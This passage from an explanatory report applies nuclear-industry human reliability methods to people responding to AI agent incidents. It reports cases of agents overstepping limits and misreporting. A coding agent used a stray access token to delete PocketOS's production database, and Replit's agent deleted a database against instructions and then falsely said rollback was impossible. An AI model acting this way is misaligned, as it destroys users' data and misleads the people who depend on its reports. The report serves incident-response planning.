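5. End the agents' jobs.
6. Replace the day's update with the approved copy.
7. Set the server to accept changes only from the release team for 12 hours.
8. Report to the incident commander.

None of the steps is difficult, but she can get them wrong in several ways. In his lecture notes, Vatn (2021) separates omission, where a person doesn't do a prescribed activity, from failures of execution, such as acting in the wrong order or too imprecisely. People who write emergency procedures need finer categories, because different errors need different remedies.

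| Error | How it could happen here | What the procedure's writer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | A phone call interrupts her after step 3, and she resumes at step 5 | Put one action on each line, with a box to tick |
| Wrong target | She closes the release team's administrator account instead of the agents' | Print the exact account name and have her read it aloud before she confirms |
| Wrong order | She revokes the credentials first, and the agents use the open administrator account to create more | Mark the steps whose order matters, and have the software refuse step 3 until she has finished step 2 |
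| Wrong value | She restricts changes for 12 minutes instead of 12 hours | Fill in the usual value beforehand, with its unit |
| Stopping early | The agents' message board goes quiet after step 4, so she assumes the job is finished | Describe the result that ends the task and how to check for it |

Many nuclear plants print their emergency procedures in two columns. The left column lists each action and its expected result, and the right column gives what to do if that result doesn't appear. For step 2, the right column might read "If the account will not close, disconnect the server." This format helps prevent responders from stopping early, because they have to look for a result before moving on.

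Layout affects how easily people miss a step. Idaho National Laboratory teaches analysts a decision tree from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the US power industry's research body. In this tree, the chance of missing an ordinary step in a single procedure is 0.003 if people mark their place and 0.01 if they don't. Those figures rise to 0.006 and 0.013 for people working from several procedures at once. If the step is hidden, for example in the middle of a paragraph or on the back of a page, the chance is 0.1. With seven ordinary steps and one hidden one, a responder who marks her place has about a 12 per cent chance of missing something, compared with 2.4 per cent if all eight are easy to see.

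Instructions with complicated conditions also cause errors. In the same EPRI method, people misread an unpractised instruction that combines "not", "and" and "or" about 5 per cent of the time, while the chance is negligible for an instruction without these words. A company can often replace such an instruction with two short questions. It should also check that its controls work the way people expect. Hanover College's *PSY 330 Human Factors* (2000), lecture slides that quote the 1980 draft of the THERP handbook, gives an error probability of 0.5 for people under stress who turn a control that works the opposite way from what they expect.

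### When the system changes during the procedure

Before the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, most emergency procedures at US nuclear plants were for a particular event, such as a broken pipe, so a crew that misidentified the event followed the wrong procedure. Afterwards the industry rewrote the procedures around symptoms, such as falling pressure, so that crews could keep the reactor safe before they knew the cause. The same approach suits AI incidents. If an agent opens an administrator account that nobody approved, a responder can close it without knowing why the agent opened it.

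Symptoms can also change while people respond to them. If the agents have an unnoticed second administrator account, they can keep replacing their credentials, so the responder can carry out step 3 perfectly and still not shut them out.

The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) includes six sample playbooks, which are procedures in a format that people or software can carry out. The playbook for prompt injection begins with a scan for planted instructions. If the scan finds any, the playbook suspends the user's session, filters the document that the model retrieved, or takes the agent offline, depending on where the instructions came from. It then alerts the security team, records the incident and ends. Another playbook, for an agent whose stored memory an attacker has corrupted, also runs through its steps once and ends.

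Neither playbook includes a check that the containment worked. A responder following the prompt injection playbook also carries out only one of its three responses, so if an attacker planted instructions in both a user's message and a document, one set of instructions could remain. Both playbooks are samples, and elsewhere the coalition advises teams to try to reproduce the attack after a fix and to monitor the system more closely while they restore it, but a responder with four minutes left will probably have only the playbook open.

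The format already allows steps to repeat while a condition holds, so the company could rewrite step 3 as "List the agents' credentials and revoke them. Repeat until the list is empty." The step would also need a time limit, in case the list never empties. For example, if the list isn't empty by 15:37, she could shut down the server and accept that customers will get their update late.

Loops and conditions make a procedure harder to follow, so a company shouldn't add them everywhere. A fixed list is easier to practise and works well for parts of the system that the agents can't change. Repeated checks belong where the agents could undo a step.

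Waiting for approval can also give the system time to change. In the coalition's sample division of roles, an engineer takes a model offline, the incident commander is accountable for the decision, and they consult legal and compliance staff. That is reasonable for a biased hiring model that has been in use for months. At 15:32 there is no time to consult a lawyer, so the company should agree with its lawyers beforehand on when responders may act without asking.

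### The chance of missing a step

THERP has an omission rate for each item in a written procedure. The rate depends on whether people check off each item as they finish it and whether the list is long (more than ten items). The eight steps would be a short list on their own, but if the company prints them as part of a 30-item response plan, the analyst uses the long-list rates of 0.003 with check-off and 0.01 without.

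She doubles them because the responder is under moderately high stress. If p is the resulting rate, and each omission is independent of the others, then

chance of missing at least one of eight steps = 1 − (1 − p)⁸

With check-off, p is 0.006 and the result is 0.047. Without check-off, p is 0.02 and the result is 0.149.

| How the responder works | Short list: rate per step before doubling | Short list: misses at least one of eight | Long list: rate per step before doubling | Long list: misses at least one of eight |
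|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ticks off each step | 0.001 | 0.016 | 0.003 | 0.047 |
| Reads the steps without ticking them off | 0.003 | 0.047 | 0.01 | 0.149 |
| Works from memory although she should use the procedure | 0.05 | 0.57 | 0.05 | 0.57 |

On these figures, printing the eight steps on a separate card could cut the company's risk by two-thirds. Making sure that people use the procedure at all would reduce the risk far more. Someone who ticks all the boxes after finishing the job loses the benefit of check-off, so the higher THERP rate applies.

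The estimates are less precise than they look. According to a 1983 NRC guide to applying THERP, the rates are usually medians, each with an error factor. The analyst divides and multiplies the median by this factor to get a range that should contain the true rate nine times out of ten. The factor here is 3. With check-off, the chance of an omission is 0.016 if all eight rates are at the low end and 0.135 if all are at the high end. Without check-off, the range is 0.05 to 0.39. The analyst can be fairly confident that check-off helps but, because the ranges overlap, much less confident about how much.

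The calculation also leaves out the other kinds of error, which the NRC guide shows how to add. In one of its examples, an operator has to work four switches in a badly laid out room. Because the four are in the same procedural step, the analyst counts one chance of forgetting them all but four chances of choosing a wrong switch. Similarly, the responder could forget step 3 altogether or pick the wrong credential on any of six occasions. The Hanover slides give an error rate of 0.003 for choosing the wrong control from a group of identical, labelled ones. Doubling that for stress gives 0.006, the same rate as for each omission. With eight chances of an omission and six of a wrong choice, the total rises from 0.047 to about 0.08.

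However, missing one step doesn't always make the task fail. The guide initially treats any error as a failure and analyzes later corrections separately. But if the task is to keep the agents from altering the update, forgetting to save the logs or report to the commander doesn't make it fail. That leaves six steps, and the chance of omitting at least one of them is 0.035 with check-off.

Steps 4 and 5 also back each other up, because either one cuts the agents off from the server. The responder still has to close the account and revoke the credentials, since the agents may have left a script running on the server. If only omitting both steps 4 and 5 counts as a failure, and the two omissions are independent, the estimate falls to 0.024. All of these estimates are well below those for diagnosis, so this company should probably work on diagnosis first.

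### Checklists in simulated crises

The best evidence that checklists help in an emergency comes from medicine. In a 2013 trial, Alexander Arriaga and colleagues put 17 operating-room teams through 106 simulated crises, such as a cardiac arrest or severe bleeding, and gave them crisis checklists in about half. Every team did better with the checklists, and overall the teams missed 6 per cent of the critical steps when they had them and 23 per cent when they worked from memory.

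In 2021 Eric Dryver and colleagues found a larger effect when they tested emergency department teams in simulated crises that included severe asthma, poisoning and septic shock. The median team carried out 39 per cent of the recommended interventions without a checklist and 86 per cent with one. Some of these interventions were less obvious than those in the surgical trial, which may be why the teams forgot so many.

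These are large improvements, and the experiments were realistic enough to take seriously. But the researchers had written a checklist for every crisis they simulated, and the teams knew they were being watched. An on-call engineer may have no checklist for the problem at hand, or may choose the wrong one.

Having a checklist also doesn't guarantee that people use it well. David Urbach and colleagues compared deaths at 101 Ontario hospitals before and after the hospitals adopted a routine surgical safety checklist. The death rate fell from 0.71 to 0.65 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance, even though the hospitals reported using the checklist for nearly every operation. Routine checklists have a different purpose from crisis ones, so this doesn't contradict the simulations, but it is a reason to watch how responders use a checklist in drills instead of counting completed checklists.

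The surgical trial also casts doubt on the THERP rates. Even with checklists, the teams missed 6 per cent of steps, ten times the 0.006 in the example. At that rate, the responder would have a 39 per cent chance of missing at least one of eight steps. The medical steps were harder, since a team often had to decide whether a step applied as well as remember it. An analyst should use the THERP rates only for steps as simple as closing a named account. If a step requires judgement, the analyst should estimate the error rate for the judgement separately or use a much higher rate for the step.

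### When one error makes another more likely

THERP has five levels of dependence between one failure and a later one, each with a formula for the chance that the second task fails after the first has failed. In these formulas, N is the chance that the second task fails when there is no dependence.

| Dependence | Chance that the second task fails | N = 0.1 | N = 0.006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 0.1 | 0.006 |
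| Low | (1 + 19N)/20 | 0.145 | 0.056 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N)/7 | 0.229 | 0.148 |
| High | (1 + N)/2 | 0.55 | 0.503 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 1 |

*Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) points out that all five formulas are weighted averages of N and certain failure. The weight on certain failure is 0, 5, 14.3, 50 or 100 per cent. When N is small, this weight therefore determines almost all of the result. Even low dependence makes a second omission about nine times as likely when N is 0.006.

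Dependence matters most when one action is supposed to back up another. If the responder's omissions of steps 4 and 5 are independent, she misses both with a probability of 0.006 × 0.006, or 0.000036. With high dependence, the probability is 0.006 × 0.503, or 0.003, which is 84 times as high. When the task needs every step, dependence instead raises the chance of completing the whole procedure, because a responder who misses one step tends to miss several, so her omissions are concentrated in fewer incidents. With complete dependence among all eight steps, the chance of missing at least one would be 0.006 instead of 0.047.

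An analyst using SPAR-H chooses the level of dependence between two tasks by checking whether the same crew does both, whether the tasks are close in time, whether they happen in the same place, and whether the crew gets new cues in between. For remote responders, "the same place" should mean the same screen, because two engineers in different cities may look at one dashboard with the same missing credential. They may also share a mistaken explanation. If the first engineer opens the call with "This is just the hacking test", the second starts from that idea, and the analyst shouldn't count him as independent because he has his own laptop. One person who does both tasks brings the same fatigue and misunderstanding to each.

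Swain and Guttmann chose the weights without a documented technical basis and recommended revising them when data became available. Analysts still use them more than forty years later. Yang and Park have begun to estimate the weights from errors that student operators made while starting up a simulated reactor. For eight example pairs of actions, the estimates range from 20 to 100 per cent. Dependence tended to be stronger when both actions used the same area of the screen, by an average of 26 percentage points after allowing for five other factors.

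These results are preliminary, as Yang and Park acknowledge. One of the estimates of 100 per cent comes from just two students who failed the first action and also failed the second, which is consistent with a true chance anywhere from about 16 to 100 per cent. Every example pair also had at least one double failure, so the examples can't show how often dependence is absent. But they do make it seem unlikely that one set of five weights is right for every pair of tasks.

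### GitLab's deleted database

On the night of 31 January 2017, GitLab, a company that hosts software projects, had an accident that involved both a wrong target and several backups that failed together. According to its postmortem and the notes it published during the incident, GitLab kept its main database on one server and a live copy on a second. Heavy traffic had caused the copy to fall too far behind, and an engineer was trying to rebuild it. He had meant to stop work earlier that evening but stayed on when the problem appeared.

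To rebuild the copy, he had to empty a directory on the second server and run a command to fill it again. The command seemed to hang because it was waiting for the main server, but neither its output nor GitLab's instructions made this clear. He suspected that files from earlier attempts were in the way and decided to delete the directory again, but he typed the delete command on the main server, whose name differed from the second server's by one digit. He noticed within a second or two and stopped the command, but it had already deleted about 300 gigabytes of data.

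GitLab then found that its backups were missing. The regular database backups had been failing because of a mismatch between software versions, and a mail system had rejected the emails that should have warned the staff. Nobody had turned on the cloud provider's disk snapshots for the database servers. The second server had no copy either, because the engineer had already wiped it for the rebuild. GitLab restored the service from a snapshot that an engineer had taken by hand about six hours earlier for unrelated testing. The restoration took about 18 hours, and GitLab permanently lost roughly six hours of database changes, which affected around 5,000 projects and 700 new user accounts.

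The engineer was probably tired, but it's unclear from the records whether he would have made the same mistake at noon, when the server names would have been just as similar and the command just as silent. GitLab planned to make its command prompts show more clearly which server a person was using, which directly addresses the risk of running a command on the wrong one. It also concluded that nobody had been responsible for testing the backups. The backup faults shared this cause, because one person who tried to restore the database each month could have discovered most of them before the accident.

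### A floor under joint probabilities

GitLab's notes listed five backup or replication methods, none of which was working reliably. An analyst who had assumed beforehand that each would fail independently 10 per cent of the time would have estimated the chance of all five failing at 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. Multiplying several modest probabilities gives a tiny number, and almost all of the true risk then comes from whatever the analyst left out.

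Many analysts therefore set a floor, or minimum, for the joint probability that several human actions all fail. NRC's *Good Practices for Implementing Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)* suggests a floor no lower than about 0.00001. Like SPAR-H's floor for single estimates, it allows for rare events outside the analysis, such as a flaw in the training everyone received. In SPAR-H, Whaley and colleagues explain, the analyst adjusts for dependence before applying the minimum. The floor is meant to cover shared causes that nobody has identified, so analysts still need to account for the known ones separately.

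EPRI has accepted a floor of 0.000001, ten times lower than the NRC's, where dependence is very low. A reasonable argument for lower floors is that higher ones can inflate the total in large risk models. Suppose a model contains 1,000 combinations of human errors, each with a true probability of 0.00000001. Their probabilities add up to 0.00001. If each is raised to the NRC's floor, the total becomes 0.01, a thousand times as much, and combinations that hardly matter may appear to dominate the plant's risk. A floor can also hide improvements, because better training no longer changes an estimate already at the minimum.

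The argument for the higher floor is that nobody can verify the smaller figures. At a company with 50 AI incidents a year, an error with a probability of 0.00001 per incident would occur about once in 2,000 years, and no company has records that could distinguish that from once in 200 years. The higher floor seems better for AI responders, though the choice should seldom matter. For example, suppose three people each have a 0.1 chance of misreading an alert, and all rely on the same dashboard and the same first explanation. Assuming high dependence, the probability that all three misread it is 0.1 × 0.55 × 0.55, or about 0.03. An analyst whose estimate for such a team is anywhere near 0.00001 has probably wrongly assumed that their errors are independent.

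## When a chance of correction may be counted

A responder who skips a step may notice in time to go back, or a colleague may notice for her. The 0.047 chance of a missed step in the example of the 200 agents leaves this out. An analyst who includes it claims recovery credit, which is a reduction in an error probability because somebody may correct the error before it does harm:

remaining error probability = original error probability × chance that nobody corrects the error, given that it happened

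If a colleague catches 45 per cent of the errors, the probability of an uncorrected error falls from 0.047 to 0.047 × 0.55, or 0.026, a credit of 0.021. The chance of correction is estimated "given that it happened" because the error and the failure to catch it may share a cause. A colleague who normally catches nine slips out of ten may catch far fewer if he is looking at the same confusing screen as the person who made them.

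### Five conditions

Suppose that at 15:33 the responder closes the release team's administrator account instead of the agents' account. The analyst can count on a correction only if all of these hold:

- Someone gets a new cue. A call from the release team to say that they can't log in is new information. A second look at the list that misled her is not.
- Enough time is left to understand the mistake, undo it and do the step properly. If the release team calls at 15:39, there probably isn't.
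- Someone is able to act, which means being free, knowing the procedure and being willing to question what the responder has done.
- That person has access to the accounts and tools the correction requires.
- The correction can still prevent the harm. The responder can reopen a closed account, but nobody can recall an altered update that customers have already installed.

If each of the five conditions holds 90 per cent of the time when the ones before it do, the correction happens only 59 per cent of the time (0.9^5). If any condition can't hold, the analyst should claim no chance of correction.

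### How analysts claim credit

In THERP, the analyst adds corrections at the end, and usually only for the errors that matter most. Swain and Guttmann gave a colleague who checks routine work a 0.1 chance of missing an error with written material to check against, and 0.2 without it. For a person who reads out the steps and watches a partner carry them out, the chance is 0.5. They allowed no credit for more than two checkers. An alarm can also prompt a correction. They put the chance that trained operators fail to respond at 0.0001 for a single alarm, but at an average of 0.25 for each alarm when more than 40 sound together.

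EPRI's cause-based decision tree method, published in 1992, makes the credit for correction depend on how the error arose. Someone who skipped a step may notice it on rereading the page, so the analyst can give credit for self-review. If the person misunderstood an instruction containing "not", "and" and "or", they will probably misunderstand it again, so the method gives no credit for rereading. An extra crew member can still halve the error probability in this case, from 0.05 to 0.025. The credit also depends on when help arrives. A nuclear plant needs roughly an hour to staff its emergency centre, so an analyst can't count on the centre's experts to correct a diagnosis 20 minutes into an emergency. A company that relies on its model developer's specialists should find out how long they take to answer at night.

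In IDHEAS, the analyst checks whether a response is feasible before estimating how likely it is to fail. *An Integrated Decision-Tree Human Event Analysis System (IDHEAS) Method* (Xing, Presley and colleagues, 2013), a draft for work inside nuclear plants, lists the conditions for feasibility as enough time and staff, available cues, procedures and training, a location people can reach, and working equipment. These are close to the five conditions above, but they don't separately include whether the action can still be undone. While mapping out the task, the analyst also marks the points where the crew could discover an error and return to the right course, and the decision trees for particular errors take these points into account. In the newer IDHEAS-ECA, the analyst divides the error probability by the recovery term.

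All three methods rely heavily on the analyst's judgement, and none of their figures comes from AI incidents. EPRI's approach seems the most useful to borrow, because it requires the analyst to identify what went wrong before naming who will correct it.

### Counting the same correction twice

Double counting is easy because the chance of a correction can enter an estimate in several places. The THERP diagnosis tables describe a whole control room crew, so their figures already include crew members correcting each other. An analyst who takes 0.01 from the table and halves it because a second operator is present has counted that operator twice. An analyst might also lower an error rate because there is plenty of time to catch mistakes, and then lower it again for the chance of catching them.

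The same correction can also be counted twice when two people build the estimate. Suppose one analyst multiplies the chance of a missed step by 0.55, giving 0.026, because a colleague from the release team will check the responder's work. A second analyst draws the fault tree for the whole incident and adds a box for "release team notices the problem", with another 0.55. The estimate falls to 0.014, but it should have stayed at 0.026 because both factors represent the same check by the same person. Analysts can catch this by writing beside each credit who would make the correction, what cue would prompt it and the minute at which it would happen. If the same entry appears twice, one of the credits must be removed.

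### PocketOS and the backups that seemed to be gone

On 24 April 2026 an AI coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a routine task in a test environment. PocketOS's founder, Crane, explains in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent ran into a credential problem, found an access token in an unrelated file, and used the token to delete a storage volume at the hosting company Railway. A single request took nine seconds to remove the database and the backups stored with it.

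PocketOS staff had mistakenly kept a token with authority over the company's whole account in a file the agent could read. Crane says nobody there knew the token could delete anything, since they had created it to manage web addresses. No cue exposed the mistake before the agent used the token, so an analyst could not claim recovery credit for it.

The other error came afterwards, when people believed that no recent copy of the data was left. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent Saturday helping customers reconstruct their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could retrieve anything newer, although it could. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes for Railway that the company keeps separate disaster backups at another site, but that the deletion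 had made backups look unavailable in the user interface.

Railway retrieved the data that weekend. *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, 2026) reports that Crane and Railway's chief executive both say this took about 30 minutes once the chief executive was involved. Abdelwahab says the customer has all its data back, and *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) describes the restoration as "apparently in full". No outsider has published a check of this, but Crane had good reason to complain if records were missing, so the recovery was probably complete. PocketOS presumably still had to merge in the bookings it took while running on the old copy.

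An analyst who used 30 minutes as the time needed would be badly wrong, because nearly two days passed before the right person acted. The correction came too late for customers who arrived at rental counters on Saturday morning and found that the staff had no record of them, but it did prevent the permanent loss of three months of data. Whether it may be counted therefore depends on which of these harms the analyst is estimating.

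It would also have been hard to justify counting a chance of recovery beforehand. After another customer lost a volume on 13 April, a Railway employee replied in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* that deletions of this kind were immediate and permanent. The 48-hour period for undoing a deletion applied only to those made through the company's dashboard. An analyst who read this reply would have put the chance of recovery at zero, which would have been right on the evidence, even though Railway found a usable backup for PocketOS about two weeks later.

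Railway has since given analysts a better reason to count a chance of correction. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) says that people can now undo a volume deletion for 48 hours, even if it came through the programming interface the agent used. The agent can still request a deletion in seconds, but people have time to notice and reverse it.

The credit applies only to that kind of deletion. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, docrocket-mad asked Railway's support forum for the same rescue after a database command had erased the tables but left the volume in place, and was told that Railway's safeguards covered deleted volumes, not commands run inside a customer's database. The two events look much the same to the business that lost its bookings. In mycal2's thread *Postgres backup restore creates volume that never attaches, then is garbage-collected*,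 every backup dated from after the data had gone, so each restore came back empty. Railway eventually rebuilt those records from the deleted data. Before claiming credit for a backup, a company should restore it and look for a record that ought to be there.

### Replit and the rollback that worked

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an app with an AI agent from the coding company Replit. He had told the agent to make no changes without permission, but it deleted the app's production database. SaaStr says the database held 1,206 executive records and more than 1,196 company profiles.

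Lemkin then asked the agent whether he could get the data back. It told him, falsely, that a rollback (a return to an earlier saved version) was impossible and that it had destroyed every version of the database. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025) quotes his post of 19 July, the day after he reported the deletion, in which he wrote that the rollback did work. Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered the data manually, which probably means he ran the rollback himself. All the accounts report that he got the data back, but nobody has published a comparison of the records before the deletion and after the recovery.

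Lemkin apparently had the time and access he needed from the start, and the deletion was reversible, but he had no reason to doubt the agent. Replit's chief executive said that the agent "didn't have access to the proper internal docs", according to TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*. But the public docs would have been enough, since a rollback includes database changes, according to a Replit guide quoted in The Stack. Lemkin told Fortune that he would have challenged the agent's claim if he had known what he knows now.

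The agent had just failed, and it had confidently answered a question it had no good information about. An analyst shouldn't count asking an agent whether its own mistake can be undone as a chance of correction. Following the provider's written instructions or asking a person at the provider is a much better check, although people at the provider can also be wrong, as the Railway case shows.

Anyone who copied Lemkin's solution today would probably use the wrong tool. Replit's *Data recovery* now states that rolling back to a checkpoint never affects the production database. Instead, someone with permission to edit production data has to restore the database to an earlier point in time, and Replit's Core plan keeps seven days of history for this. Separating the test and production databases is an improvement because an agent working on a test version can do less damage. But an analyst who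 based a recovery credit on the 2025 incident would have to recalculate it to account for the different tool, the time limit and the permission requirement.

PocketOS and Lemkin both got their data back, but these two cases are little evidence of how often other victims do. Tom's Hardware also covered a case with a worse reported outcome in *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*.

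### Knight Capital's correction

A correction can do harm even when all five conditions seem to hold. The best-documented example predates modern AI agents. On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, started using new software on the eight servers that sent its orders to stock exchanges. The US stock market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), described what happened in a 2013 order.

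A technician had failed to copy the new software to one of the eight servers. That server still held code that Knight had stopped using years earlier, and a setting in the new orders switched it on. The old code was supposed to stop sending orders to the exchanges once it had filled a customer's order, but an earlier change had broken the part that kept count, so it kept buying and selling. In about 45 minutes, Knight made roughly four million trades while trying to fill 212 customer orders, and it lost more than $460 million.

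Knight had missed two chances to correct the original omission. No second technician checked the installation, and Knight had no written procedure that required it. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error connected with the old code. The emails weren't designed as alerts, and staff didn't generally read them when they arrived. An analyst who had counted "automatic warning before opening" as a chance of correction would have relied on a cue that staff were unlikely to notice.

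During the trading, Knight's staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new software from the seven servers where it was working properly. This was a sensible guess, because a fault that begins on the day of a software change usually comes from the change. But removing the software made the problem worse, because the old code remained on those servers and incoming orders now switched it on there too.

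The formula for recovery credit has no place for this, because it assumes that a correction either works or leaves things as they were. A rough way to include it is to add up the expected harm. Suppose a correction stops the harm 45 per cent of the time, has no effect another 45 per cent of the time, and makes the harm eight times as large in the remaining 10 per cent. Compared with doing nothing, the expected harm is:

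0.45 × 0 + 0.45 × 1 + 0.10 × 8 = 1.25

So attempting the correction increases the expected harm by a quarter, even though it is far more likely to succeed than to backfire. These inputs are invented, and the SEC didn't calculate how much of Knight's loss came from the seven servers. It is safer to test an uncertain correction on one server before applying it to the rest. If the harm is growing by the minute, it is usually better to stop all the servers first. Knight would have had to halt its order system and turn customers away for the morning, which would have been embarrassing but would have cost much less.

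### The worked example, assembled

The estimate for the 200 bug-fixing agents can now include a chance of correction. It covers three ways to fail. The responder may not recognise by 15:30 that she has to stop the agents, she may lack the access to do it, or she may make an error in the procedure. The probabilities are:

- 0.34 for diagnosis, from SPAR-H (0.3356 before rounding).
- 0.05 for access, which is an assumption based on the invented figures for the invoice company's stop path.
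- 0.047 for execution, from THERP (0.0470), counting any missed step as a failure.

Suppose a colleague follows the procedure on a printed card and checks each step as the responder finishes it. With THERP's 0.1 chance that a checker misses an error, the execution estimate becomes:

if the checker is independent: 0.0470 × 0.1 = 0.005

at high dependence: 0.0470 × (1 + 0.1)/2 = 0.026

High dependence is the more reasonable assumption, because the two are on the same call, looking at the same list of accounts, minutes before the deadline. It gives a 0.55 chance of a miss, close to the 0.5 that Swain and Guttmann gave for a pair who work through the steps together. If stress doubled the checker's own miss rate to 0.2, execution failure would rise only from 0.026 to 0.028. The company would therefore gain more from having him watch the server's own record of accounts on a separate screen than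 from training him to check better.

The response succeeds only if diagnosis, access and execution all succeed:

total failure = 1 − (1 − 0.3356) × (1 − 0.05) × (1 − 0.0259) = 0.385

That rounds to 0.39. The calculation treats the three failures as independent, but this makes little difference. The total would be 0.34 if the failures overlapped as much as possible and 0.41 if they never happened together.

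Now suppose that a second team reviews the diagnosis, and that it is as likely to be wrong as the first, with a probability of 0.3356. The chance that both are wrong is:

if the teams are independent: 0.3356 × 0.3356 = 0.113

at high dependence: 0.3356 × (1 + 0.3356)/2 = 0.224

With these values, the formula for total failure gives 0.18 and 0.28. The table compares these results with those of other changes the company or the analyst could make. Each row shows the effect of one change on the estimate of 0.39.

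| Change | Total failure |
|---|---|
| None | 0.39 |
| Nobody checks the procedure | 0.40 |
| The checker is independent | 0.37 |
| Access never fails | 0.35 |
| A second team reviews the diagnosis, at high dependence | 0.28 |
| A second team reviews the diagnosis independently | 0.18 |
| The company rewrites its diagnostic guide | 0.16 |
| The analyst uses HEART's 0.80 for diagnosis | 0.81 |

Diagnosis matters far more than execution here. A perfect procedure, carried out perfectly, would still leave the total failure probability at 0.37, while perfect diagnosis would reduce it to 0.07. Rewriting the guide so that it no longer hinders diagnosis would reduce the probability slightly more than adding an independent second team, and the company would have to rewrite it only once. The two teams also wouldn't be independent if they both used the bad guide.

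This combination of SPAR-H and THERP is only an illustration. The methods divide up tasks differently, so an analyst doing this for a real company should use one method throughout or explain why the two can be combined. Also, the SPAR-H base rate for diagnosis comes from a THERP table for a whole crew, so the 0.34 may already reflect some of the help a second team would give.

The second team could also talk the responder out of a correct diagnosis. At high dependence, the review does more harm than good if the team does this more than about 17 per cent of the time. The company can prevent this harm by letting either team order a stop without the other's agreement, but this causes more needless stops.

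The review also takes time. If diagnosis takes a median of 20 minutes with the same spread as before, it comes too late 31 per cent of the time, and including this raises the total probability of failure without a review from 0.39 to 0.57. A second team working alongside the first lowers it to 0.50 at high dependence. But if the review starts only when the first team has finished, and takes 10 of the 30 minutes, diagnosis is too late half the time. The total is then 0.64 at high dependence and 0.59 even if the teams are independent, so the company would do better without the review. The second team should start when the alert arrives at 15:00 and work from the server's logs before hearing the first team's view.

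## How far the estimates can be trusted

The 0.39 estimate for the 200 bug-fixing agents uses SPAR-H and THERP figures from nuclear plants and an invented access figure. None of these inputs comes from people who respond to AI failures. Researchers have twice tested methods like SPAR-H and THERP by asking analysts to predict how control room crews would perform, then comparing the predictions with what the crews did.

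### Fourteen crews at Halden

The larger test used a full simulator of a nuclear control room in Halden, Norway. NRC's *The International HRA Empirical Study* describes how 14 licensed crews handled a burst tube in a steam generator and a loss of the steam generators' water supply. Each accident had a plain version and a harder one with missing or false readings, and the crews didn't know what was coming. Thirteen teams of analysts produced 14 sets of predictions for 15 defined tasks, using methods that included SPAR-H, HEART, CREAM, ATHEANA and versions of THERP. The assessors reviewed the predictions before they saw the crews' results.

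| Task after a burst tube | Crews that failed |
|---|---|
| Notice within five minutes that a relief valve is leaking, with no clear sign of it | 7 of 7 |
| Identify and isolate the damaged steam generator, without radiation readings | 7 of 14 |
| Reduce the pressure, with a pump problem as a distraction | 2 of 14 |
| Reduce the pressure, plain version | 1 of 14 |
| Identify and isolate the damaged steam generator, plain version | 1 of 14 |

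A "failure" is often a task completed late. All 14 crews eventually isolated the steam generator in both versions, and the study's summary lists the plain version as a success for every crew.

As a group, the analysts ranked the harder tasks in roughly the right order, but many gave the two hardest tasks failure probabilities that were much too low. One team put the chance of missing the leaking valve at 0.025. If that were right and the crews' results were independent, the chance of all seven crews missing it would be about 6 in a trillion (0.025^7). The team had assumed that crews following the right procedure had already diagnosed the problem. An analyst of AI incidents could easily make the same mistake about a responder who has opened the right playbook.

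The analysts also disagreed with each other. Even after NRC set aside the highest and lowest prediction for each task, the rest typically differed by a factor of about 100 for the burst tube and about 10 for the loss of water. No method was consistently high or low, so an analyst can't treat any one method's estimate as a safe upper limit. HEART gave a higher diagnosis estimate than SPAR-H for the 200 agents (0.80 against 0.34), but it may not do so for other tasks.

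The results also cast doubt on how analysts treat dependence. In the harder loss-of-water accident, seven of ten crews failed to start an emergency cooling method before the steam generators dried out, but all seven started it in time to protect the reactor core. Under THERP's "high" dependence, each crew would have had at least a 50 per cent chance of failing again, so the probability of all seven succeeding would have been below 1 per cent. Most analyst teams used the THERP formulas and were too pessimistic. NRC suggests that analysts give more weight to new information that arrives after the first failure, and less to whether the same crew is using the same procedure. For the 200 agents, a second team that gets a fresh alert may therefore fail less often than the high-dependence formula predicts.

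### Nine teams and four methods

At Halden, almost every method had only one team, so nobody could tell whether a poor prediction came from the method or the team using it. *The U.S. HRA Empirical Study* (Forester, Liao and colleagues, 2016) reports a follow-up at an American plant, with at least two teams using each method. Nine teams predicted how four crews would perform in three scenarios. Unlike the Halden analysts, these teams could also visit the plant and interview its trainers.

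In the hardest task, an electrical panel failed, setting off a cascade of alarms, and the pumps that circulate the reactor's coolant then lost the water that cools and seals them. The crews had about eight minutes to stop those pumps and start a backup pump. All four crews noticed the problem several minutes late, and none started the backup pump. Three crews also failed the second-hardest task within its time limit. No crew failed the other two tasks.

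The highest prediction was 10 to 30 times the lowest for most tasks, and about 1,000 times the lowest for the easiest. Teams using the same method usually agreed to within a factor of ten, which was better than expected, but some of that agreement was accidental. For example, two teams used ASEP, a simplified version of THERP. After interviewing trainers about the hardest task, one team concluded that the crews' training was inadequate, while the other thought the crews' experience would help. Their estimates were fairly close, but a plant manager might have paid for more training after reading the first team's analysis and not after reading the second's.

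Small differences in timing sometimes changed the estimates greatly. Forester and colleagues calculate that, with one method, changing an assumed time for the hardest task from seven minutes to nine would raise the error probability from 0.01 to 1. The analysts' time estimates also tended to be too short. In the easiest scenario, two teams of analysts expected crews to isolate a steam generator in 10 and 12 minutes, but the crews took 14 to 21. A company that asks its engineers how long they would need to stop an agent should expect their estimates to be too short as well, and should time them instead.

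The predictions were somewhat better than at Halden, perhaps because of the plant visits or because some of the analysts had taken part before. Four crews are too few to show which method is best, but the results do show that the 0.34 for diagnosis in the agent example is imprecise, since another competent team using SPAR-H could plausibly have arrived at 0.03.

### What the simulator databases cover

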